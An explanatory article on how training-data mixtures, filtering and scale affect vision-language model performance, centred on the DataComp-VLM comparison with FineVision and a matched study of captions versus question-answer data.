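# Training-data composition and scaling in multimodal models: how much better data gains, and on which tasks

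## What is varied when only the training data change?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts and charts, describe photographs, find objects in a scene and solve problems that include diagrams. The composition of a model's training data, also called the mixture, is the share that each type or source of data contributes. For example, a mixture might be a third captioned web photographs, a fifth questions about scanned documents, and the rest plain text. A developer who wants a better VLM can make the model larger, train it on more data, or change the mixture.

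*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) begins its history of vision-language models (VLMs) with models that extended the text model BERT to images. CLIP followed in 2021. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million captioned web images, so that a picture and its caption received similar numerical representations. Most current VLMs instead join an existing image encoder to an existing language model, which often costs much less than training both from scratch. According to *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, VLM papers have typically described their training mixture as some number of billions of image-text pairs and focused on encoders, connectors and later training.

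### The parts of a VLM and the stages of its training

The image encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. A small network called the connector or projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's text as input and generates the answer. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a fully open vision-language model project, the projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes them through two network layers.

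Images use up tokens, the units in which language models count text (a short word is about one token). DatologyAI's models turn a large image into up to twelve tiles plus a thumbnail, at 243 tokens each, so one detailed scan can take 3,159 of the 4,096 tokens in a sequence. A ten-word caption takes perhaps fifteen. The token budget in those experiments, meaning all the text and image tokens a model processes in training, including repeats, was 25 billion. That would cover about eight million such scans, or many more small photographs.

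Training usually begins with alignment, in which developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on captioned images. In mid-training, they unfreeze everything and train on a much larger set of captioned images. Instruction tuning follows. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* used 558,000 captioned images for alignment, 85 million for mid-training, and 22 million requests with answers for instruction tuning. Commercial developers often continue by training on human preferences and then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The large mid-training stage is fairly new in open models. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) describes an older recipe in which the language model was trained on images mainly during instruction tuning.

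Most experiments on data composition take place in the large stage before instruction tuning, which many papers call pretraining. DatologyAI made all its interventions in this stage and ran no later ones. *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of mixtures, used 8 billion tokens for alignment, searched for good mixtures with all parameters unfrozen, and compared the resulting models with released ones before any further instruction tuning. An exception is *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), in which AI agents choose instruction-tuning data for existing base models.

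The name of a training stage does not reliably indicate what kind of data it uses. For example, DatologyAI's "pretraining" corpus, MAmmoTH-VL, consists of instruction data.

### Four types of data

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 160 datasets totaling 6 trillion tokens into caption pairs, interleaved documents, text-only data and instruction data.

Caption data pairs images with descriptions, but the descriptions vary greatly between datasets. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) quotes a web-scraped caption, "front panel bracket cover for suzuki", from a set whose captions average 9.8 words. Captions in PixMo-Cap, which was built by first having people talk about an image for 60 to 90 seconds, average 169 words.

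Interleaved documents, such as a repair guide with a photograph after each step, keep images and text in their original order. The Obelics collection consists of web pages of this kind. Developers include text-only data largely to preserve the language model's existing skills. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) describes a widely used training set that includes 40,000 conversations users had with ChatGPT and then uploaded.

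Instruction data pair a question or request about an image with an answer. In *Caption First, VQA Second*, Zou, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph with the question "What animal is running on the grassland?" and the answer "Dog". Their caption for the same photograph is "A Shiba Inu dog running along the grassland." For grounding, which means locating an object in an image, the answer is box coordinates written as text. Their baseline mixture, which they regard as standard practice, was 28% captions, 17% questions and answers, 40% plain text and 15% other multimodal data, such as text recognition and the operation of computer screens.

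### Four operations on a training set

The simplest change is to add data. This makes training longer if the token budget grows, but under a fixed budget the new examples replace old ones or reduce how often each example is repeated.

Filtering removes individual examples that a person or a scoring model rates as poor. In the filtering track of DataComp, an earlier benchmark for CLIP-style training, the organisers fix the pool (12.8 million image-text pairs in the small version), the compute, the architecture and the tests, and participants choose only which pairs to keep.

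Changing the mixture alters each source's share of the data but not the examples themselves. Rewriting keeps the images and replaces the text, while synthesis creates new examples. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* used a captioning model to write new captions for all 85 million of its mid-training images. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports paired runs on three video collections that differ only in whether the captions are original or rewritten.

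In practice these operations overlap. A strict filter removes more from messy web captions than from hand-made chart questions, so it also changes the mixture. Adding a source changes the mixture too. Xie and colleagues added one dataset for optical character recognition (OCR, reading text in images) in several ways. When they appended it to the existing data, OCR scores rose by 1.5 percentage points (pp), scores on general tasks fell by 1.1 pp and the overall average rose by 0.1 pp. When they held the total budget and the share of OCR data fixed, so that the new dataset replaced only other OCR data, OCR scores rose by 0.3 pp and the average by 0.2 pp. Most of the OCR gain from appending the dataset therefore came from having more OCR data of any kind. The two gains in the overall average are too close to rank the methods.

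DatologyAI's pipeline removes duplicates, filters, rebalances the mixture and adds synthetic examples, all before one training run. A comparison with the untreated corpus measures the combined effect of these four steps, and isolating the effect of each would require further runs.

### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from the resources spent on it. The standard one comes from text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

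$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

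The marginal return is the fall in loss from one further unit of something. Differentiating the formula with respect to each variable, and reversing the sign so that an improvement is positive, gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial N} = \frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha+1}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta+1}}$$

Both returns shrink as their variable grows, but neither reaches zero. Each depends only on its own variable, so in this formula an extra billion tokens lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. This is an assumption built into the formula, and it matters when asking whether better data help strong models less.

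Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. With the text values, doubling the tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.060, and doubling them again lowers it by a further 0.050. Doubling the parameters instead lowers it by about 0.037. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the first doubling of the tokens takes about as much compute as doubling the parameters, but lowers the loss more. Compute is best divided where the two doublings would lower the loss by about the same amount, or more exactly where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

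The formula has known weaknesses even for text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the compute of the fitted runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss is an imperfect proxy for task performance.

The bigger problem for data composition is that $D$ only counts tokens. A token from the Suzuki caption counts the same as one from a carefully annotated chart or one the model has already processed three times. Any difference between them can only be reflected in the constants, which are fitted to one mixture and need refitting for another. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and the best division of compute between parameters and tokens barely changed. But that result doesn't show which corpus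 would produce the more useful model. Even the losses are hard to compare, because $E$ differs between corpora. Repetitive text, for example, is easier to predict, whatever the model has learned from it. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula with terms for mixture, transfer between modalities and repetition.

### Why the comparison has to be matched

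A matched-compute comparison measures how much training tokens differ in value by training the same model twice, with the same recipe and token budget, and changing only the data. Zou and colleagues ran one with a 3-billion-parameter model and about 100 billion tokens per run, keeping the images the same and changing only the kind of text attached to them. The runs have to match in tokens rather than examples. With equal numbers of examples, a run with 169-word captions would use more tokens than one with 10-word captions, and might do better simply because it trained for longer.

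Xie and colleagues write performance as a function of the shares of broad categories, the allocation among datasets within each category, and the total budget. A small change in performance is then the sum of the effects of changing each one. When a team adds new datasets and retrains, all three change together, and the team observes only the sum.

Comparisons between released models are less informative about data, since much else differs too. Zou and colleagues list the multimodal pretraining tokens for three generations of Alibaba's Qwen-VL: 1.4 trillion, 4.1 trillion, and about 2.2 trillion. They take the drop in the latest generation as a sign that token counts alone do not explain performance. That seems right, but any improvement can't be credited to the data mixture, because the VLMs build on text-only Qwen models that also changed. According to the same table, training for those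 models grew from 7 trillion to 36 trillion tokens over the same generations.

Architecture can account for differences as large as those that people attribute to data. The 8-billion-parameter *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* model beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 18 of 27 benchmarks, but it has a different image encoder, a newer language model and different training data. In a separate test from the same project, with the language model and training data fixed, replacing a CLIP encoder with the one from Qwen2.5-VL, which also changed the image resolution, raised the average score on OCR and document benchmarks from 52.3 to 62.9.

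Later training further confounds these comparisons, and the bias can go either way. DatologyAI compared its models, which had only been pretrained, with public models that had also gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so the gap probably understates the effect of its data. After 80 billion tokens of further multimodal training, Xie and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model matched Qwen3-VL at the same size, with both averaging 62.5. However, their image encoder came from Qwen3-VL, so their model partly benefits from Qwen3-VL's own training. They call this comparison "descriptive rather than causal" and base their argument on matched runs.

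Matched runs still differ by chance. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI trained each configuration from three random seeds. For the uncurated 2-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between seeds on a single capability averaged 2.47 percentage points, and was 14.2 for grounding. A two-point difference on one capability between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The token budget also excludes the compute that another model used to write synthetic captions.

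### How benchmarks turn answers into one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and its score is usually the percentage a model gets right. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25%. *DatBench* (2026), also from DatologyAI, took AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, removed the options and had a language model judge whether each free answer matched the reference. Average accuracy across 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. For questions that make no sense without their options, DatBench uses circular evaluation, which repeats each question with the options in rotated positions and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Some questions barely test vision, and models could answer over 70% of those in the popular set VQA-v2 without the image. For grounding, the scorer divides the area that the predicted and correct boxes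 share by the total area they cover, and counts a hit if the ratio passes a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7.

Papers then average across benchmarks, generally with equal weights. Xie and colleagues take the mean of 16, after rescaling MME from a maximum of 2,800 points to 100. Weighting benchmarks equally can still give some skills more weight than others. Of the 27 benchmarks in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, ten test general questions about images and six test reasoning, so the paper also reports an average for each group. DatBench instead sorts its questions into nine capabilities, which DatologyAI averages with equal weight. The choice of benchmarks can greatly change the measured gain. On 11 benchmarks, DatologyAI's curated 2-billion-parameter model beat its matched baseline by 15.4 pp on average, but without the four grounding benchmarks the gain was 4.8 pp.

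## Can a better mix of data do more than a larger model?

In the widest public test so far, replacing one training set with a better one raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter VLM by 5.4 pp and that of a 2-billion-parameter VLM by 1.1 pp, with the architecture and token budget unchanged at each size. Moving from the 2-billion to the 8-billion-parameter model, with eight times as many training tokens, raised the score by more than better data did at either size. This gain was also larger on the better data, at 11.9 pp compared with 7.6 pp on the weaker data.

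The test is DataComp-VLM (DCVLM for short), which Farina and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in August.

### How the benchmark works

DCVLM is a benchmark that ranks datasets rather than models. Participants keep the model and training recipe fixed and change only the training set. They may filter out individual examples, change the mixture, change the format (for instance, by turning a caption into a question and answer) or change how often training samples from each source. Even the largest budget, 200 billion tokens, is only about 3% of the common pool of 6 trillion, so every entry leaves out most of the available data.

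*DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project page from the European supercomputing agency EuroHPC JU, lists the project's initial questions: how effective the common filters are, how their usefulness changes with model scale, how best to mix different sources, and whether the benefits of curation persist through instruction tuning. The agency awarded the project 82,500 node hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, for December 2025 to June 2026. The plan covered models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the finished study goes up to 8 billion, with token budgets from 6.25 billion to 200 billion.

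The Hugging Face model card for mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model* describes one of these scales, labeled "medium". The model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 25 billion tokens, which took about 640 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. It uses InternVL-2.5, an existing open VLM architecture, with a 300-million-parameter image encoder and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5. The card describes the model as "pretrained from scratch", but both of these parts were already trained, and only the training that joins them starts from scratch.

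If compute scales with parameters times tokens, the medium run takes eight times as much as a 1-billion-parameter run on 6.25 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter run on 200 billion tokens takes 32 times as much as the medium run. Since the medium run takes 640 hours, the smallest would take about 80 and the largest about 20,000. A Leonardo node has four A100 chips, each perhaps a third to a half as fast as an H100, so the whole award would cover around 200 medium runs but only five to eight of the largest. Repeating the largest run with several random seeds would use much of the award, which limits how much confidence the results at that scale can support.

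DCVLM has up to 52 evaluation benchmarks in nine domains. The headline scores come from a core suite of 33 tasks, which the model card sorts into six categories: general understanding, knowledge, OCR and charts, vision-centric tasks (which depend on looking closely at the image), multilingual tasks and text-only tasks.

### Mixing helped and filtering did not

Farina and colleagues conclude that a good training set comes from "data mixing, not filtering". They compared caption-heavy, balanced and instruction-heavy mixtures, and found that the instruction-heavy ones scaled better than the caption-heavy ones and that the gains grew with scale. They used this result to build a dataset, DCVLM-Baseline, which is 70% instruction data, 15% text-only data, 10% captions and 5% interleaved documents.

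DCVLM-Baseline is 70% instruction data and 10% captions. That is 17.5 billion and 2.5 billion tokens in a 25-billion-token run, or 140 billion and 20 billion in a 200-billion-token run. This is quite different from common practice, since the mixture that Zou and colleagues regarded as standard had more captions than questions and answers.

The null result on filtering seems odd, since the original DataComp was entirely about choosing which web image-text pairs to keep. The most likely explanation is that DCVLM's pool consists of datasets that other teams had already published, usually after cleaning them, whereas DataComp started from raw web captions, most of them poor.

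Filtering may remove little from such material. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) built FineVision, the strongest open training set before DCVLM, by merging more than 200 public datasets, and had language models rate every question-and-answer turn from 1 to 5. Over 97% of turns scored 4 or 5 for formatting, and over 85% did for relevance. (They also found that filtering the corpus harder did not help, which a later section covers.) DCVLM's null result on filtering therefore applies to pools like its own and shouldn't be extended to raw web data.

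Mixing also involves two decisions that Xie and colleagues treat separately, the shares of broad categories and the allocation inside each, and the two may not matter equally. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 2.5 billion tokens, pooling all the quality-filtered datasets in proportion to size gave an average of 56.6. Better shares for the broad categories raised it to 57.1, and better allocation inside each category raised it to 58.2, which accounted for more than two thirds of the total gain. Their categories are capabilities, such as OCR or video, while DCVLM's are data types, so the gain might divide differently there. Still, the result suggests that the 70/15/10/5 recipe only partly explains why DCVLM-Baseline is good, and that the choice of instruction datasets within the 70% probably matters a lot too.

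### Small trials can pick the wrong mixture

Teams rarely have the compute to compare mixtures at full size. They run small trials and scale up the winner, which works only if the mixtures rank the same at both scales. In DCVLM the ranking apparently changed. According to summaries of the study, the instruction-heavy mixture was the worst of the three at the smallest scale and the best at larger ones. A team that ran only the smallest trial would have rejected this mixture, which Farina and colleagues went on to adopt.

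A small extension of the scaling law from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a fixed model size the error of a model trained on mixture $m$ is

$$e_m(D) = F_m + \frac{B_m}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $F_m$ is the error that would remain after unlimited training on that mixture, and $B_m$ sets how much error there is still to remove along the way. Let mixture 1 be caption-heavy and mixture 2 instruction-heavy. If instruction data are harder to learn from at first but lead further in the end, then $B_2 > B_1$ and $F_2 < F_1$. The two curves cross where

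$$D^{*} = \left(\frac{B_2 - B_1}{F_1 - F_2}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The caption-heavy mixture does better in any trial shorter than $D^{*}$, and the instruction-heavy mixture does better in any longer one. $D^{*}$ is hard to guess because of the exponent. With $\beta = 0.28$, the value for text, doubling the ratio inside the brackets multiplies $D^{*}$ by about 12, so similar pairs of mixtures can cross at very different points.

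The reason instruction data would start slowly is less clear. One plausible explanation is that a new VLM must first learn to connect pictures with words, which captions teach directly, while a mix of charts, geometry problems and screen operation divides early training among many tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues saw something similar within single training runs. Their FineVision model trailed the models trained on three older, narrower datasets for the first few thousand steps, then overtook them all after roughly one pass through the data. They attribute the slow start to tasks that the older datasets lack. An early comparison would have ranked FineVision last or nearly last, but by the end it led by 5.1 to 14.3 pp.

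Model size may also shift the best mixture. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) reports that the best share of visual data was 10–20% for a model with 1 billion parameters and larger for one with 79 million. In DCVLM's released results, the 8-billion-parameter model has four times as many parameters as the 2-billion model but also eight times as many training tokens, so the widening advantage could come from either increase.

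There is evidence on the other side. Xie and colleagues searched for mixture shares using only 2.5 billion tokens per trial, then reused the winner without adjustment at larger budgets:

| Training tokens | Size-proportional baseline | Searched mixture | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 56.6 | 58.2 | +1.6 |
| 5 billion | 58.2 | 60.2 | +2.0 |
| 10 billion | 59.7 | 61.1 | +1.4 |

The recipe also led by 1.2 percentage points on a 32-billion-parameter model and was ahead on 13 of 16 benchmarks. Its lead did not reverse or grow. Taken at face value, this means small trials are adequate for choosing a recipe.

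But this was an easier test than DCVLM's. Its largest token budget was 4 times its smallest, compared with 32 times in DCVLM. Every run came after the alignment stage and used Qwen3-VL's image encoder, so much of the early learning that connects images with text was already done. The search also started from the average of published recipes and changed one category at a time, which probably kept the candidate mixtures fairly similar. Xie and colleagues showed that the winner of the small trials still beat the baseline at 10 billion tokens, but they did not repeat the search at that size, so another mixture might have done better.

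Both findings can be true. A small trial after a proper alignment stage can distinguish a sensible recipe from a careless combination of datasets. It seems much riskier to rank sharply different mixtures, such as 70% captions against 70% instruction data, on a model that has barely learned to interpret images. Trials at two compute budgets would help, because a mixture that trails at the smaller budget but is closing the gap at the larger one is worth testing further. By the rough estimate above, ten trials at DCVLM's medium scale would use about a third of the compute of one run at the largest scale, while ten at the smallest scale would use about 4%. The smallest trials save a lot of compute but risk choosing the wrong recipe for the largest run.

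### The lead over FineVision

FineVision, the dataset DCVLM-Baseline was compared with, contains 24.3 million samples, 17.3 million images and 9.5 billion answer tokens. Its nine categories include charts and tables, mathematics, science, general questions about images, and two kinds of OCR. In earlier tests by Wiedmann and colleagues on a model with 460 million parameters, it beat three older collections on 11 benchmarks: The Cauldron by 12.7 pp, Cambrian-7M by 5.1 pp and LLaVA-OneVision's collection by 14.3 pp.

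On the 33 core tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 51.7 when trained on DCVLM-Baseline and 50.6 when trained on FineVision. With 8 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the DCVLM-Baseline model scored 63.6, a lead of 5.4 percentage points. Summaries of the paper report a lead of 0.3 percentage points at the smallest scale.

DCVLM-Baseline's lead over FineVision reflects all the differences between the two corpora, including their choice of datasets, the share given to each and the total quantity of data. It doesn't show that instruction data beat captions, because FineVision is in question-and-answer format throughout. Wiedmann and colleagues wrapped ordinary captions in prompts such as "Describe this image" and turned classification labels into questions. FineVision is therefore the more instruction-heavy of the two by format, while DCVLM-Baseline adds plain captions,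 web documents and a fixed share of text. The evidence for instruction-heavy mixtures comes from the comparison of the three mixtures.

The amount of data may be a limit at the largest scale. InternVL-2.5 uses up to thirteen tiles per image, counting the thumbnail, at 256 tokens each. If every FineVision image used that maximum, the images would come to about 58 billion tokens, and one pass through the corpus, including questions and answers, would be roughly 70 billion. A 200-billion-token run would then make nearly three passes, or perhaps four or five, since many images surely use fewer tiles. A 25-billion-token run would probably not finish one pass.

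How much repetition hurts a VLM also matters for DCVLM-Baseline, which needs 140 billion tokens of instruction data at the top scale, about twice what FineVision could supply in one pass at maximum resolution. The best-known evidence comes from text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating a text corpus up to about four times worked almost as well as using fresh text, and that further repeats quickly lost value. If multimodal data behave the same way, three passes through FineVision would explain little of the 5.4 pp gap, while six or seven could explain a good part of it. Repetition might well hurt more with instruction data than with text, since a short answer such as "Dog" is easy to memorise, although most of the tokens in such an example belong to the image.

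The lead also seems to grow too fast for the simple formula. If the two corpora share the exponent 0.28, differ in $F$ and $B$, and respond alike to model size, then a lead of 0.3 pp at 6.25 billion tokens and 1.1 pp at 25 billion implies a lead of about 1.8 pp at 200 billion and never more than 2.8 pp. The actual lead at 200 billion was 5.4 pp. Even if the lead measured at 25 billion were a full point too low by chance, the formula would give only about 3.8 pp. This is a rough check, because loss and accuracy are different quantities and the 0.3 is the least certain of the three numbers, but it suggests that something beyond a steady difference in data quality widened the gap. The obvious candidates are that FineVision ran short of fresh examples and that larger models make better use of DCVLM's mixture. Training 8-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from each corpus, before examples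 start to repeat, would help to tell these apart.

Benchmark leakage is another complication. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 1.02% of FineVision's images closely matched images in public benchmarks. When they removed the matches and retrained, their model's average score fell by 1.6 pp. They released the corpus with the matches included, because visual similarity alone doesn't prove that a test question has leaked. Models trained on the released version may therefore score slightly too high on similar benchmarks. The 1.6 pp drop is larger than DCVLM's lead at 2 billion parameters, but the two measurements come from different models and test suites, and any leakage in DCVLM-Baseline would shift the comparison in the opposite direction.

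### What the 2-billion-parameter model gained and lost

An average lead of 1.1 pp suggests two nearly interchangeable datasets. The scores by category, from the model card by mlfoundations, show otherwise:

| Category | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| OCR and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
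| Vision-centric | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |
| **Core average** | **50.6** | **51.7** | **+1.1** |

The model trained on DCVLM-Baseline is much better at general questions about images and much worse at reading text and charts. These differences nearly cancel, and its small average lead comes mostly from multilingual tasks.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. The seed-to-seed variation in *20/20 Vision Language Models* is a rough guide, since the model there also had 2 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens. Grounding accounts for most of the average variation there. If that average covers nine capabilities, the other eight vary by about 1 pp each, and the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 1.4 pp. The 1.5 pp gains on vision-centric and text-only tasks are about that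 size, so they are weak evidence. The 2.1 pp loss on knowledge is not much stronger evidence. The differences of +7.0 and −6.1 pp are four to five times the typical 1.4 pp variation, too large to be noise. If the categories vary independently, the overall lead of 1.1 pp is about two standard deviations, so it is probably real, though the evidence is not strong.

The core average also depends on how many tasks each category contains. A plain mean of the six category scores gives 51.3 against 50.4, a lead of 0.9 pp. Leaving out the multilingual category cuts the lead to about 0.4 pp. The ranking reverses for a developer who cares mostly about documents. FineVision is the better training set at this scale if OCR and charts make up more than about 27% of the score and the other five categories share the rest equally.

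FineVision is probably strong in OCR because of its contents. Three of its nine categories (charts and tables, plain transcription, and questions about documents) involve reading text in images, and its document questions tend to have long answers, which give the model more to learn from per image. DCVLM-Baseline uses 30% of its budget for captions, web documents and plain text, none of which trains a model to read a bar chart. The other 70% is instruction data, so the broad shares alone can't explain the difference. Its instruction datasets must contain a smaller share of document data than FineVision does, or weaker document data.

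The OCR deficit may have closed at 8 billion parameters, where the average lead is nearly five times as large, but an average can't show whether it did.

### Better data against more parameters

Matched scores at two scales allow a direct comparison between changing the data and changing the scale. At the larger scale, DCVLM-Baseline scores 63.6, 5.4 pp higher than FineVision, so FineVision scores 58.2.

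| | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 50.6 | 51.7 | +1.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 58.2 | 63.6 | +5.4 |
| **Gain from scale** | **+7.6** | **+11.9** | |

Scale gives the larger gain in both columns, but it takes 32 times the training compute, or five doublings. Each doubling added about 1.5 pp on FineVision and about 2.4 pp on DCVLM-Baseline. If the FineVision rate held, a model trained on that dataset would need around 12 times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter run to reach 63.6. The real figure would probably be higher, since returns to compute usually diminish. By the same calculation, the better data are worth only about 1.7 times the compute at 2 billion parameters.

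According to summaries of the paper, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on DCVLM-Baseline matched an 8-billion-parameter model trained on FineVision, which is the best support for the claim that better data can do more than a larger model. The scores in the table make this plausible. A straight line between the two DCVLM-Baseline scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, reaches 58.2 at about 6.6 times the compute of the medium run. That is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 83 billion tokens, and is about a fifth of the compute used for the 8-billion-parameter run. Even if the smaller model was trained on the full 200 billion tokens, it took half as much compute to train as the larger one. It would also take about half as much compute to run, which for a widely used product could matter more than the saving in training.

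Xie and colleagues provide an independent but smaller estimate of the exchange rate. Their searched mixture scored 58.2 with 2.5 billion tokens, the same as the baseline mixture with 5 billion, and 60.2 with 5 billion, slightly more than the baseline with 10 billion. In that setting, the better mixture was worth about one doubling of the training tokens. They trained models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, but their results can't be used to compare a better mixture with a larger model, because the scoring seems to have changed between the two sets of runs. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't there, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 51.9, 17 points lower than the 4-billion-parameter model in the scaling runs, which scored 68.9.

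The size of a data gain also depends heavily on the baseline. The 5.4 pp gain is over the best open competitor. DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* reports a larger gain, 11.7 pp on 20 benchmarks, but it compares a corpus with a curated version of the same corpus, so the two gains can't be used to rank the methods. FineVision's mixture was also not tuned. Wiedmann and colleagues call its category shares a good starting point that others could improve by sampling some categories more and others less. Reweighting FineVision after a search like that of Xie and colleagues might regain a point or two.

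Mixtures with equal token budgets also don't use exactly equal compute. The image encoder in the 2-billion-parameter model processes 1,024 patches for each tile, which a later step merges into 256 tokens, so the encoder processes four patches for every image token that reaches the language model. With a 300-million-parameter encoder and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, an image token takes around 1.8 times as much compute as a text token, assuming that training updates both parts. If images supplied 80% of the tokens in one mixture and 60% in another, the first would use about 11% more compute at the same token budget. The difference shrinks in larger models because the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, an image token takes only about 1.2 times as much compute as a text token. The difference in compute is too small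 to cast doubt on the 5.4 pp, but at the medium scale it is one more reason not to rely on the 1.1 pp.

Model size is also a slightly odd quantity here. A team that moves from a 2-billion to an 8-billion-parameter VLM mostly swaps in a larger language model, which another company has already trained on trillions of tokens of text. The VLM developer gets that model's knowledge without having to train for it, and the token budget doesn't include the earlier training. Part of the gain attributed to scale in the table therefore comes from the other company's pretraining. This matters for anyone who wants to read the table as a general law about parameters and data, but not for a developer choosing among ready-made language models, since the larger one is available either way.

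The DCVLM runs also leave some natural alternatives untested. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, well below the largest open VLMs, so the lead may keep widening, level off or shrink in larger models. Larger models were also trained on more tokens, which is sensible for finding good models but makes it hard to tell how 8 billion parameters would do with 25 billion tokens, or 2 billion parameters with 200 billion. The models in the 2-billion-parameter comparison are base models, tested before any instruction tuning, and according to the model card should not be expected to follow instructions reliably. Most developers would tune such a model on several million more questions and answers before releasing it, which might erase part of the lead, particularly on tasks where one corpus simply gave the model more practice at answering in the expected form.

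## Does the content of the data count, or the form of the task?

One possible explanation for the 70% share of instruction data in DCVLM-Baseline is that answering questions about images teaches a model something that describing them does not. Researchers at vivo AI Lab argue instead that captions already hold nearly everything the questions do, and that models improve when the training data contain more knowledge, whatever its format. Zou and colleagues tested this with matched runs that kept the images fixed. Swapping questions for captions changed the average on general image benchmarks by less than half a percentage point. Scores on some individual tasks changed much more, though, and the second half of the study fits its main claim poorly.

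### How much a caption leaves out

The dispute predates current VLMs. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced visual question answering, in which a system answers free-form questions about a picture, and measured how well people do without the picture. People answered correctly 40.8% of the time from the question alone, 57.5% with a one-sentence caption as well, and 83.3% with the image. The caption closed about two fifths of the gap between having only the question and having the image.

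Modern captions are much longer and contain much more information. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had VLMs describe 657 images, then gave only the descriptions to a text-only model, which answered about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. GPT-5 got close to 98% right when it could see the images, and the text-only model scored about 9 pp lower using GPT-5's captions. The loss was 5.0 pp on product pages, 6.7 pp on documents and 13.8 pp on scenes for robots, where questions are often about position and activity. Lengthening captions from 21 to 317 words raised scores by 33.8 pp on average, but going on to 471 words added only 0.35 pp.

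These results concern captions that replace an image at test time, but they give a rough idea of how much new information could come from adding questions to the training data. For documents and product pages, questions would probably add little if the captions are long and good.

The form of the task could still matter when the information is the same. A question makes the model find a specific detail, while a caption can begin with whatever is most obvious. But VLM training usually computes the loss only on the text the model has to produce, so the answer "Dog" provides about one token to learn from, while a full description of the same photograph provides dozens.

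### The same images with three kinds of text

Questions and answers made up 17% of the baseline mixture in these 100-billion-token runs. For the caption-only run, a model captioned the images in that 17%, and the captions replaced the questions and answers. For the synthetic run, a model turned those captions into 5 to 15 questions and answers per image, so the questions could cover only what the captions mentioned. The rest of the mixture stayed the same.

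Scores here run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Tests | Baseline (original questions) | Caption-only | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine general image benchmarks | 0.602 | 0.597 | 0.605 |
| Ten in-house image tasks | 0.403 | 0.404 | 0.389 |
| Three general text benchmarks | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.512 |
| Four in-house text tasks | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.671 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zou and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the variation between seeds has to be estimated from other models. If each benchmark score varies by about 1 pp between seeds, roughly as it does for DatologyAI's models on benchmarks other than grounding, the difference between two nine-benchmark averages would typically vary by about 0.5 pp. The caption-only model's 0.5 pp deficit is therefore consistent with no effect, but also with a real loss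 of 1 pp.

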